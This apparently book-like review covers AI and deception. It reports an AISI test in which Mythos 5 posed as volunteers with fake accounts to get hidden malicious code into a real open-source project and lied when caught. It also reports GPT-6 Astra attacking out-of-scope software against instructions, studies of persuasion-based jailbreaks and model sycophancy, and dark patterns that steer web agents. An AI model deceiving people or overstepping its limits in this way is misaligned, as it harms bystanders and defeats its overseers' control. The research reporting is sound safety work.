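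In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive real people without being told to, unlike in the cases above, where a criminal or a researcher playing one had decided to deceive somebody. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the attempt, which happened while the institute was testing seven models on a *cyber range*, a simulated company network in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times on two versions of the range. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks so that it could see the most the models could do.

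In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that these are counts, not rates. By AISI's numbers, at least one such action occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are rough because the runs were not independent, as some agents found and reused accounts that others had left behind, and because a mistake in the instructions made some runs harder.

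In the worst run, which lasted 34.5 hours, Mythos 5 searched the internet for words from the range's fictional setting and found a real open-source project whose name matched by coincidence. The project and its developers had no connection to the test. Open-source projects publish their code and let strangers propose changes, which a *maintainer* reviews. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a computer inside the range would download the project's next release, so malicious code in that release would give the agent access.

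The agent then went through all four stages of social engineering.

- **Research.** It collected the email addresses of two developers and studied their public activity, according to Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*. The Hacker News adds that it estimated when its target would be online.
- **Pretext.** It posed as a volunteer who had fixed a bug. The fix was real, but the agent had hidden malicious code behind it.
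- **Trust.** It used a second account to pose as an independent user who had checked the change and found it safe.
- **Request.** It asked the maintainer to accept the change, in public and in private messages under invented names.

This user model covered only who the developers were, how to reach them and when they worked, all from public pages. It included no guesses about anyone's personality. The agent relied instead on the customs of open-source projects, where a useful fix and a second opinion count in a contributor's favour.

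The agent also adapted when people resisted. A member of the public grew suspicious, ran the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer that it was malicious. The agent denied this, edited its earlier posts to look harmless and said the malicious code had been left in by accident. It replaced the hidden code twice after people caught it. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to delay the second account's comment so that the support would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its verification.

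The maintainer refused the change and closed the request. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the agent was still pressing for approval when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it could not establish whether anyone had opened the private messages. In another run, GitHub, the website that hosts such projects, suspended an account the agents had been using, and Mythos 5 appealed the suspension while posing as a human.

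AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after the first unauthorised actions, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It has since begun adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. Researchers must now justify giving an agent internet access, which is no longer the default. The institute is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

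### Who chose to deceive?

AISI chose only the goal for its agent, whereas a criminal who uses a model to write phishing emails also chooses the victim and the lie. In the earlier formula, *V* was the value of solving the challenge, and the set of possible actions *M* included lying to strangers. AISI says the agent was never instructed to deceive and that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task.

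The test conditions explain part of this. Willison finds it unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. AISI had also asked for a break-in, and deceiving staff is a normal part of a break-in. In several runs, the faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, and Gooding reports that this happened in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid social engineering. Still, some agents overstepped even when they had the right instructions, and the task did not require involving two unconnected developers.

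Explicitly prohibiting the behaviour may not be enough to prevent it. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had run supply chain attacks on software outside the scope of a security test, despite being told not to (Markovic, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*). The model used fake accounts and deceptive code submissions, as Mythos 5 had, though Gooding reports that the projects in those tests were simulated. So the behaviour isn't limited to one company's model.

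It is less clear whether Mythos 5 knew it was dealing with real people. In August, AISI called the evidence mixed. AISI later recreated the session, paused the model just before it submitted the malicious code, and warned it of the risks. Deutscher reports that the model went ahead after appearing to convince itself that the target was simulated. Anthropic's researchers suggest a kind of "momentum", in which the model's notes on its earlier actions imply that somebody has approved the plan.

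If the model really believed that the maintainer was fictional, the incident is weaker evidence that the model is willing to deceive people, but it is no more reassuring about safety. An agent that decides its surroundings are fake whenever a warning gets in the way of its task will also treat real people as fictional, and a real maintainer has no way to correct it.

All of this happened in tests, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog discusses a related case from ordinary use, in which an agent published a personal attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code. Public shaming is pressure rather than fraud, but it also uses research on a person to punish or overcome a refusal.

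The safeguards differ depending on whether a criminal uses a model to deceive people or an AI agent chooses deception by itself. A developer can train its model to refuse requests for phishing emails and can ban customers who make them, but a criminal may switch to a model that anyone can download and modify. When an agent chooses deception by itself, its operator wants to prevent the harm and can restrict which websites the agent reaches or require a person's approval before the agent contacts anybody.

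### Using the same methods for defence

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. An AI could personalise these tests as it does attacks, by predicting what each employee will believe. But good evidence suggests that the usual training does little. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran ten simulated campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. The failure rate of trained employees was only 1.7% lower than that of untrained ones.

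*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), an earlier study at a large company, had worse results. It followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that the lessons shown after a click did not make people more resistant, and may even have made them more likely to click. Neither study tested personalised, AI-written training, which might work better, but a company should ask for evidence before paying for it.

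Using models to spot phishing emails works better than training people to do it. In the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised well over 90% of phishing emails, including some that had looked harmless to people, and raised few false alarms. Even a low false alarm rate matters when most email is genuine. Suppose one email in a thousand is phishing, and a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of genuine emails. Only about one in eleven flagged emails would be phishing, and staff may learn to ignore the warnings.

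Frauds that unfold over weeks are much harder to detect than phishing emails. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through popular safety filters, which caught none of them. A filter can look for the request in a phishing email, but weeks of friendly messages look like friendship until the sender brings up an investment. By then, the victim trusts the sender too much to heed a warning.

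Employees can also protect each other by reporting suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues found that these reports work well as a collective alarm, and that employees keep making them over long periods. If 50 people receive the same email and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92%. Personalisation weakens this defence, because each person gets a different email and the chance that anyone reports a given one falls to 5%.

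The same kind of warning helped the open-source project. The agent made its main request on a public page, where a stranger could test the code and warn the maintainer, but nobody else could see the private messages. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier. Organisations depend less on anyone noticing a false message if two known people must approve every change, or if staff must confirm a payment by calling a number they already have.

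## Persuasion techniques used on language models

People can also try to persuade AI systems, for example to get help that a model is supposed to refuse. Attacks on a model's safety training often use technical tricks, such as strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *PNAS*, May 2026) tested whether ordinary persuasion would be enough. The team, which included the psychologist Robert Cialdini, used his seven principles of influence.

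### Seven principles and 126,000 conversations

Cialdini's principles describe cues that make people more likely to say yes. In one classic experiment on authority, nurses followed improper medical orders more often when the caller claimed to be a doctor. For each principle, Meincke's team wrote a prompt that used it and another of similar length, tone and context that did not. Each prompt asked for help making one of six regulated substances.

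The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason in writing before they reply. They ran every combination of model, substance (six), principle (seven) and prompt version (two) 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another model rated each reply as no compliance, partial compliance (some of the answer, without key details) or full compliance. Its ratings correlated with those of two human raters at about 0.73. The percentages below count partial and full compliance together, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026).

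| Principle | What influences people | Complied without it | Complied with it | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Consistency with something they have already agreed to | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | The standing of an expert or official | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54% | 63% | 9 |
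| Liking | Praise or similarity | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour that calls for one in return | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

Even without persuasion, the models complied with 35.3% of requests that they should have refused, so more than two thirds of the compliance in the persuasion condition would probably have happened anyway. The baseline is high partly because the researchers picked substances that models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, which makes an effect easier to detect. Because of this choice, the baseline doesn't estimate how often models comply with dangerous requests in general, and the study doesn't show that persuasion works on requests that models always refuse.

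The column without persuasion also shows how much ordinary wording affects compliance. Its seven prompts put the same six requests to the same three models, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, a 38-point spread that is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. With other wordings, the principles could easily have ranked differently, and Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general ranking.

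Wording mattered even more in the team's pilot study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). It asked GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before replying, to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted drug. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. But even without persuasion, compliance with the drug request was 0.7% with one prompt and 99.9% with another. When the researchers tried five more requests, the average gain from persuasion was 28 percentage points instead of 39.

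The 16-point gain in the main study is much smaller, and Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant. That is plausible, but the requests, prompts and rating scale changed along with the models. Neither study compared the same model with reasoning on and off, a test that would show how much reasoning helps.

### Larger and later models

The *PNAS* study calls its three models "frontier" models, but they are their companies' smaller, cheaper models. The evidence on larger models is mixed. In a small follow-up to the pilot, persuasion raised the larger GPT-4o's compliance in only half the cases. In the rest, GPT-4o already complied nearly always or hardly ever, which left no room for an effect.

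Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the door-in-the-face technique, which the *PNAS* study left out. Someone using it asks for a lot, gets a refusal and then asks for less. In the original experiment on people, published in 1975, the technique raised agreement from 16.7% to 50%. Jordan tried it on nine models with 60 questions that each asked for a critical opinion about a type of institution. Models often decline such questions, though the answers aren't dangerous.

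| Model | Answered when asked directly | Answered after refusing a larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The technique worked on four of Anthropic's models but backfired on Haiku 4.5 and on the largest OpenAI and Google models in the test, so bigger models are not reliably harder to persuade. Jordan had chosen questions that Opus 5 sometimes refused, but this can't explain why the technique backfired on other models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro started with almost the same refusal rate as Opus 5 and its rate changed in the opposite direction.

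The result for Opus 5 doesn't show a general way around its safeguards either. When Jordan used requests from public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable such as instructions or code, no model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) does find a stable ranking of techniques. The researchers gave five openly available models pairs of harmless instructions that contradicted each other. Without any added text, the models usually tried to follow both. The researchers then put a short social appeal, based on one of 13 strategies, before the second instruction. Compared with nonsense text in the same place, these appeals made models between 43% and 233% more likely to follow only the second instruction. The strategies ranked in much the same order for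 all five models, with an agreement of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That order differs from the one in the *PNAS* study. Reciprocity was among the strongest strategies for Geng and colleagues but tied for weakest in the *PNAS* study. Social proof was among their weakest but had the third-largest effect on compliance with the drug requests. Different models seem to respond similarly to the same phrases, but a set of phrases working on one kind of request is weak evidence of how well its principle will work on another. Geng's team had about 30 phrases for each strategy, and the effects varied widely even within a strategy.

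### Why would social cues affect a model?

Meincke and colleagues think imitation is the most likely explanation. Models learn from human text in which people defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments, so these cues make an agreeable reply more likely. They call this behaviour "parahuman". Training on human feedback could strengthen it, since raters reward polite and cooperative replies. Rewarding such replies can also make models sycophantic.

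Some of the effects can be explained without social psychology. Language models tend to continue the pattern of the text they are given, and in the commitment test the conversation already contained an example of the model complying with a milder request of the same kind. Jordan cites earlier work in which adding examples of refusals to a conversation made models refuse more, which fits this explanation. But in Jordan's experiment, answering a harmless question on the same topic first made all nine models less likely to answer the critical one, by about 18 points on average, so a friendly exchange beforehand is not enough by itself to increase compliance.

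Other cues carry useful information. Suppose 70% of the people who ask a sensitive medical question have a good reason, and that these people are twice as likely as the others to mention professional training. Someone who mentions it then has an 82% chance of having a good reason, so a more open reply makes sense. But anyone can type the claim. Once people with bad reasons make it just as often, it carries no information and the probability goes back to 70%.

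This account fits authority but not flattery, because praise for the model has no bearing on whether the request is safe. Imitation and training to be agreeable better explain the effect of flattery. The gain from liking was also among the smallest, at 7 points.

Simple imitation does not easily explain several other findings. Companies train their models on broadly similar human text, yet the door-in-the-face technique had opposite effects on different models, so later training must also matter. The effects in the pilot were also about ten times as large as is typical in experiments on people. A direct test would compare the same model before and after its training on human feedback, but none of these studies made that comparison.

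Models may also reproduce the results of famous experiments because they have read about them. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran Solomon Asch's conformity experiment on language models. In the experiment, people judge the length of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer, and about 37% of their answers go along with the group. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt presented the task as routine, but conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. In those replies, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed with either prompt.

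The prompts in the *PNAS* study did not mention an experiment, so this can't account for its results. But it does show that a model can produce a human-like result without being generally susceptible to the pressure that affects people. Bose also found that gpt-oss-120B showed no sign of the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what has already been spent on it, even though human text contains many examples of the effect.

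### Noticing the technique

The models in the *PNAS* study sometimes recognised persuasion. One model's reasoning included the line "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when a model detects a tactic, and that they had to make their appeals subtler for newer models. The 16-point gain therefore comes from refined appeals, and cruder ones might achieve less. In Knowledge at Wharton, Meincke says newer models are harder to persuade but doubts the problem will ever disappear.

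The door-in-the-face technique backfired on some models, but it isn't clear that this happened because they detected it. None of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentioned a tactic. However, Jordan looked only at the replies, and a model might notice a tactic in its reasoning without mentioning it to the user.

### Giving up correct answers

Users can also push a model into changing a factual answer, often without offering any argument. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) asked four models 200 questions in reasoning and mathematics, then told them flatly that they were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 correct answers to 49, GPT-5.2 went from 133 to 114, and Gemini 3 Pro lost only three. Claude and GPT started out almost equally accurate, so the difference in their final scores comes from how they respond to contradiction.

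Some later models are much harder to sway. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. A simulated student then presented a correct solution but insisted that it was wrong, claiming that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. GPT-6 Astra confirmed that the student's work was correct 96.5% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so 92.5% of the time. On problems they had solved themselves, models rejected the student's correct solution between 1.6% and 50.0% of the time, depending on the model.

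It is reasonable to take an answer key seriously, but a model that can solve the problem has better evidence of its own. Some of the rejections may also have been ordinary mistakes. Apostolakis and colleagues did not test the same correct work with a calm student, so they can't isolate the effect of the student's insistence.

Telling a model not to give in to users' false beliefs does not reliably work. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that such beliefs led Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao to give wrong answers. An instruction against sycophancy raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but did not improve the other two.

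Users who push back often suggest an answer too. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the effects of disagreeing and suggesting an answer separately, using short factual questions and fairly small open models. Suggesting the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with the model. Suggesting a plausible wrong answer made many correct answers wrong. Disagreeing without suggesting an answer made correct answers less stable but rarely fixed wrong ones. Much of what looks like deference to the user may therefore be a tendency to repeat an answer that appears in the prompt, which again takes little social psychology to explain.

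### Refusing to be corrected

A model that never gives in would be no better than one that gives in too easily, because it would also reject legitimate corrections. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both faults in the same models, including GPT-4o. Choosing an answer made the models more confident in it and less likely to change it. Yet they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, compared with advice that supported it.

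Whether a challenge does more good than harm depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple formula. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *k* the share of those that the model abandons after a challenge, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The challenge changes accuracy by

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,c-a\,k$$

so it helps only if *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*). Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then expressed doubt about their answers without giving a reason. With up to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words) for its reply, a Qwen model that had been right 66.0% of the time corrected 43.2% of its errors and abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers. Its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its errors, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, though that change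 was not statistically significant.

The formula implies that, at the same rates, a challenge is worse for a more accurate model because it has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose. If a model were right 95% of the time but, like that Qwen model, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, the same challenge would lower its accuracy by almost 11 points. As models become more accurate, they therefore need to abandon correct answers less often.

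Lee found that an empty challenge could lead to many corrections, while Tran found that it led to hardly any. The tasks probably explain the difference. A model with room to reason can rework a problem and choose from four options, but reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Tran also asked for brief answers. One Qwen model repeated 81 errors when asked again. Further requests corrected two of them and a new chat corrected none, but giving the model the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%.

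Making models harder to persuade can also make them less likely to accept corrections. Lee used steering to stop the Qwen model from abandoning correct answers in a version of the test where it answered without reasoning. This worked completely, but the model's correction rate also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports a similar problem with training. Models trained only to resist persuasion lost the ability to accept correct answers from others, while training on examples of both resisting and accepting persuasion gave the best overall accuracy.

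### When responding to social cues is useful

Geng and colleagues argue that susceptibility to social cues is "not necessarily a flaw". A user in a hurry, for example, wants the essential point first. Meincke and colleagues suggest that users might get better work from a model by encouraging it and giving it candid feedback, as a good manager would, though they did not test this.

Cues such as urgency or a claimed identity cause trouble when they affect decisions they have no bearing on. Urgency is a good reason to shorten an explanation, but it doesn't make a dangerous explanation safe or a wrong answer right. Claims about identity are harder to handle, because a user's profession can affect what a model should reveal. If the information could do serious harm, a company can check the person's credentials outside the conversation, so the model doesn't have to judge by how convincing the person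 sounds. The problem is greater for agents, which also read appeals from strangers on the web pages they visit.

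## Deceptive web design and AI agents

An AI agent that buys a present or books a hotel for someone has to use websites whose owners have spent years learning how to influence human visitors. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how these *web agents* work. The agent observes the page through a screenshot, the page's code, or the accessibility tree (a simplified description that browsers produce for software that helps disabled people). A language model uses this observation and the user's request to choose the next action, such as a click. Software carries out the action, and the cycle repeats with the changed page.

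Designers developed dark patterns for people, who get tired, hurry and follow the crowd. Many would also work on AI agents, even though agents don't get tired. A pre-ticked box takes effect unless someone unticks it, and a confusing sentence can mislead any reader. Claims about popularity or low stock reach the model as text alongside the user's request, and social cues in text can change what a model does.

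### A bouquet with a vase

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a bouquet for under $30. The agent finds one for $22 and goes to the checkout, where the shop has already added a $6 vase. The order meets the request as written, but the user didn't ask for a vase. To avoid buying the vase, the agent has to notice it, realise that the user wouldn't want it, and remove it.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks with traps like this one. An agent that bought both the flowers and the vase would count as having completed the task and as having been steered. Language models generated candidate tasks, and people checked them, rejected almost 70% and kept 600. The other 100 tasks used archived copies of real websites. In every task, the agent could avoid the dark pattern and still do what the user wanted.

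Each generated task also had a control page without the dark pattern. On these pages the agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never reached the unwanted outcome. The dark patterns steered the six main agents in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. On the real websites the rates were 55% to 71% for agents and 33% for people.

The table gives the results for the generated tasks, with a simple average for the six agents.

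| Dark pattern | How it works | Agents steered | People steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Adds costs, products or commitments without asking | 70% | 55% |
| Urgency | Hurries the decision with countdowns or claims of low stock | 69% | 23% |
| Misdirection | Favours one option through layout, guilt or confusing wording | 55% | 23% |
| Social proof | Claims that other people are buying or praising something | 86% | 18% |
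| Obstruction | Makes an option that the designer dislikes harder to take | 94% | 44% |
| Forced action | Makes an unwanted step look necessary, such as opening an account | 62% | 34% |

The vase is an example of sneaking, which fooled people more than any other pattern. The gap between agents and people was widest for social proof.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's computer-use agents did better in a smaller test of 60 tasks, with steering rates of 47% and 42%. But they failed more than a quarter of the tasks outright, which may partly explain the lower rates, since an agent that gets stuck before checkout can't be steered into buying anything.

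### Why another benchmark found no gap

In *SusBench*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that agents and people were about equally good at avoiding dark patterns. They used a browser extension to insert the patterns into 55 live consumer websites and wrote 313 tasks. The 29 human participants avoided the patterns 67.5% of the time, and the five agents between 62.4% and 68.3%. All but four participants believed the patterns came from the websites.

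People fell for a similar share of the patterns in both studies, 31% in DECEPTICON and 32.5% in SusBench. The difference is therefore in the agents' results, even though both studies used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The results are similar for extras like the vase. In SusBench, agents left a preselected option in place 75% of the time on average and people 56% of the time, close to DECEPTICON's figures for sneaking.

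The two papers' results differ most on social proof, which steered agents 86% of the time in DECEPTICON but only about 7% in SusBench. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. In SusBench's example, a claim about popularity promotes a free trial that the user never requested, so an agent that sticks to its task will press "No, thanks". DECEPTICON includes vaguer requests, such as one to buy the "best" air fryer. If the user hasn't said what makes an air fryer good, a claim that everyone is buying a particular model looks relevant.

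The mix of patterns helps explain the gap, because SusBench's average includes designs that only make one button more prominent, which agents almost always resisted. Differences in scoring don't explain it. SusBench excluded the 6% to 13% of runs in which an agent never responded to the pattern, while DECEPTICON counted every attempt, and if anything that should make DECEPTICON's agents look better.

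SusBench's samples also limit its findings. Its participants were young, well educated and shopped online at least once a week, whereas DECEPTICON recruited 200 people through a research website. SusBench tested each agent on only about 30 to 40 examples of each pattern, so it could have missed moderate differences. It is probably the better guide to how agents shop when given precise instructions, while DECEPTICON is probably better for cases where the user leaves the agent to judge. Both studies suggest that a person should check the basket for preselected extras.

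### Overlooking, obeying and being persuaded

An agent that buys the vase may have been tricked in something like the way a person is, but one simpler explanation is that the model never received the relevant information. SusBench tested Claude Sonnet 4 on pop-up adverts, some of which had a close button that was hard to see. The model avoided 66% of them when it saw only screenshots and 93% when it also received the page's code.

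When adverts were disguised as ordinary buttons, the advantage reversed. The screenshot version avoided 84% of them and the other version 47%. In some cases, the software that marked the buttons for the model had left out the small "Advertisement" label above them. Each figure comes from about 30 tasks, so the percentages are imprecise, but the model's attitude to advertising does not easily explain the reversal.

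Ersoy and colleagues report that an agent called BrowserUse ignored a request for political donations when the request was the only dark pattern on a news site, but clicked "donate now" when three pop-ups were added. The agent worked from the page's code and could click on things behind a pop-up without closing it, which a person could not do.

Agents can also notice a deceptive design element and leave it alone because the user's request doesn't mention it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 dark patterns. On one page, a box for sharing the user's information was already ticked. An agent running on Claude 3.7 noted that the box was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". The agent failed to infer what the user would want, which can happen even when an agent isn't susceptible to pressure.

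Some errors are slips in reasoning. In DECEPTICON, an agent encountered a website with the question, "Do you oppose not allowing us to share your personal information with ..." The agent recognised the double negative as deceptive and worked out that opposing "not allowing" meant allowing. It then answered yes, which allowed the sharing it was trying to refuse.

The air fryer task looks more like persuasion. A pop-up urged visitors to buy a particular air fryer before it disappeared. When allowed only a little reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed this as marketing and chose another. When allowed much more, it closed the pop-up but later reasoned that the promotion "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product", and bought the promoted one. Even here, Gemini may have made an ordinary mistake in weighing evidence, since some promoted products are popular or good.

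*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth et al., 2026) tested such cues on a larger scale, in 3,600 shopping trips with six models released by 2026. The agents had to buy food for a meal with friends, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. On some trips the shop had preselected one product, and on others a label said that it had the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product the cue favoured, so an agent that ignored the cue would have picked the favoured product half the time.

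| Cue | Chose the favoured product, no reasoning | Chose the favoured product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

These effects are large but aren't necessarily mistakes. The user had expressed no preference between two cartons of milk, so choosing the one that other customers liked is sensible, and accepting the preselected carton does the user no harm. A better test of bias would give the user a clear preference and check whether the cue overrides it.

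An agent that reasons more is slightly more likely to reconsider a preselected choice, but it also pays more attention to the product information on the page. That attention is useful when the information is true and relevant, but it also makes it easier for a seller to mislead the agent with made-up claims.

### Are more capable agents easier to steer?

DECEPTICON's most worrying result was that better models seemed more vulnerable. Deceptive designs steered the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model, 44% of the time and the largest 74%. Raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget from 256 to 16,384 tokens increased its rate from 38.5% to 71.2%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 changed little, from 67% with low reasoning effort to 70% with high.

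Weak agents have low susceptibility to dark patterns partly because they often fail before reaching them. Ersoy and colleagues ran six agents through 88 scenarios that each contained one dark pattern. All six used GPT-4o, yet their susceptibility ranged from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern, with an average of 41%. Agent-E avoided the pattern but failed the task in 66% of runs, so its low susceptibility is weak evidence that it is safe. The researchers watched 50 recordings of such failures by the three weakest agents. In most of them, the agent got stuck in a loop or gave up before it reached the dark pattern.

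A more useful measure is how often an agent both completes the task and avoids the dark pattern. All six agents did poorly on it, with fairly similar rates of 13% to 22%.

Incompetence also explains part of the result for Gemini. With the smallest reasoning budget, at least 45% of its attempts ended in neither success nor the outcome the designer wanted. Raising the budget to 2,048 tokens increased its success rate from 16% to 38.5% and its steering rate from 38.5% to 58%. The further increase to 16,384 tokens does seem to have done harm, since success fell to 27% while steering rose to 71%.

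Results from newer models suggest that this weakness was specific to the 2025 models. In *Before Acting, Change the State*, Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) ran the same 88 scenarios with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. It fell for 29.5% of the dark patterns and completed the task safely in 60.2% of runs, almost three times the best rate among the six GPT-4o agents. Some of the improvement may come from the software around the model. The agent was still vulnerable on more cluttered websites, and in 68 scenarios with several dark patterns, it fell for at least one of them 54.4% of the time.

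More reasoning clearly helped agents in *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), which tests them in simulated marketplaces that favour some products over others. On the general shopping site, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, bought the best product 51.7% of the time with low reasoning effort and 90% with high effort. GPT-5 and older models, all tested with low effort, never bought the best product.

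The type of request may also explain why the two benchmarks had different results for longer reasoning. Every task in CAVEAT has one correct answer that follows from the user's stated criteria, so a model that reasons longer can check its choice against them. If the user asks only for the "best" air fryer, a model that reasons longer may rely on the advertising instead.

### Marketplaces with goals of their own

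A marketplace can steer an AI agent without making any false statements. CAVEAT covers nine simulated marketplaces, including sites for groceries, short-term lodging and freelance work. Li and colleagues built a neutral version of each marketplace and a version that used eight common sales methods, including sponsored listings, rankings that bury some products, and fees that appear late. Both versions had the same products, prices and facts, and the true price and features were always available before purchase.

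Let *R* be the share of runs in which the agent buys the product that is best for the user, with *E*₀ the neutral marketplace and *E* the one that steers. The damage done by steering is

$$\Delta=R(E_0)-R(E)$$

Across five model families, *R* fell from 78.6% to 17.3%, a drop (*Δ*) of 61.3 percentage points. The marketplace chose its layout to serve its own *V* in the formula for choosing a message, and the agent didn't correct for this.

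The experiment exaggerates how often this would happen in practice. The favoured products never included the best one, whereas a real marketplace may promote a product that suits the user well. All eight methods also operated at once. But single methods also led to many worse choices. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice every time on the neutral shopping site and 63.3% of the time when sponsored placement was the only change.

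The researchers also moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Agents had already viewed and rejected the product in most runs, so greater visibility can't fully explain the increase in purchases.

The problem was worse in larger catalogues. In a marketplace with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort found the best product 90% of the time in the neutral version and in none of 50 runs in the other version. In all 50, it bought an acceptable product from the first page. Stopping early saves time if the marketplace ranks products by how well they suit the customer, but it lets a marketplace with other aims control what the agent buys.

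### Defences and human supervision

Warning an agent about dark patterns helps only a little. In DECEPTICON, definitions and examples in the prompt reduced steering from 75% to 63% on average across four agents. Having a second model point out the pattern reduced it to 46%, but the researchers assumed that this model always identified the pattern correctly. When they tested detection separately, models noticed the pattern in only 63% to 73% of tasks. Even after a correct warning, the agent still has to work out how to get around the pattern.

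Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, trained a model to vet each click before the agent makes it, and report that this reduced deception by 53.8%. The benefit may not carry over to other settings. When Yang and colleagues gave their agent one part of the system, a set of written lessons from past failures, it fell for 34.1% of the patterns in the 88 scenarios, compared with 29.5% without the lessons.

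Vetting an agent's clicks also misses manipulation when the click itself is correct. If a shop has added a warranty to the basket, the agent still has to press the checkout button to buy what the user wanted. Yang and colleagues' own system, Veer, predicts the effect of the next action and compares it with what the user authorised. It then removes the warranty, checks that it is gone, and lets the agent continue. Veer reduced steering in the 88 scenarios from 29.5% to 4.5% and raised safe completion from 60.2% to 85.2%.

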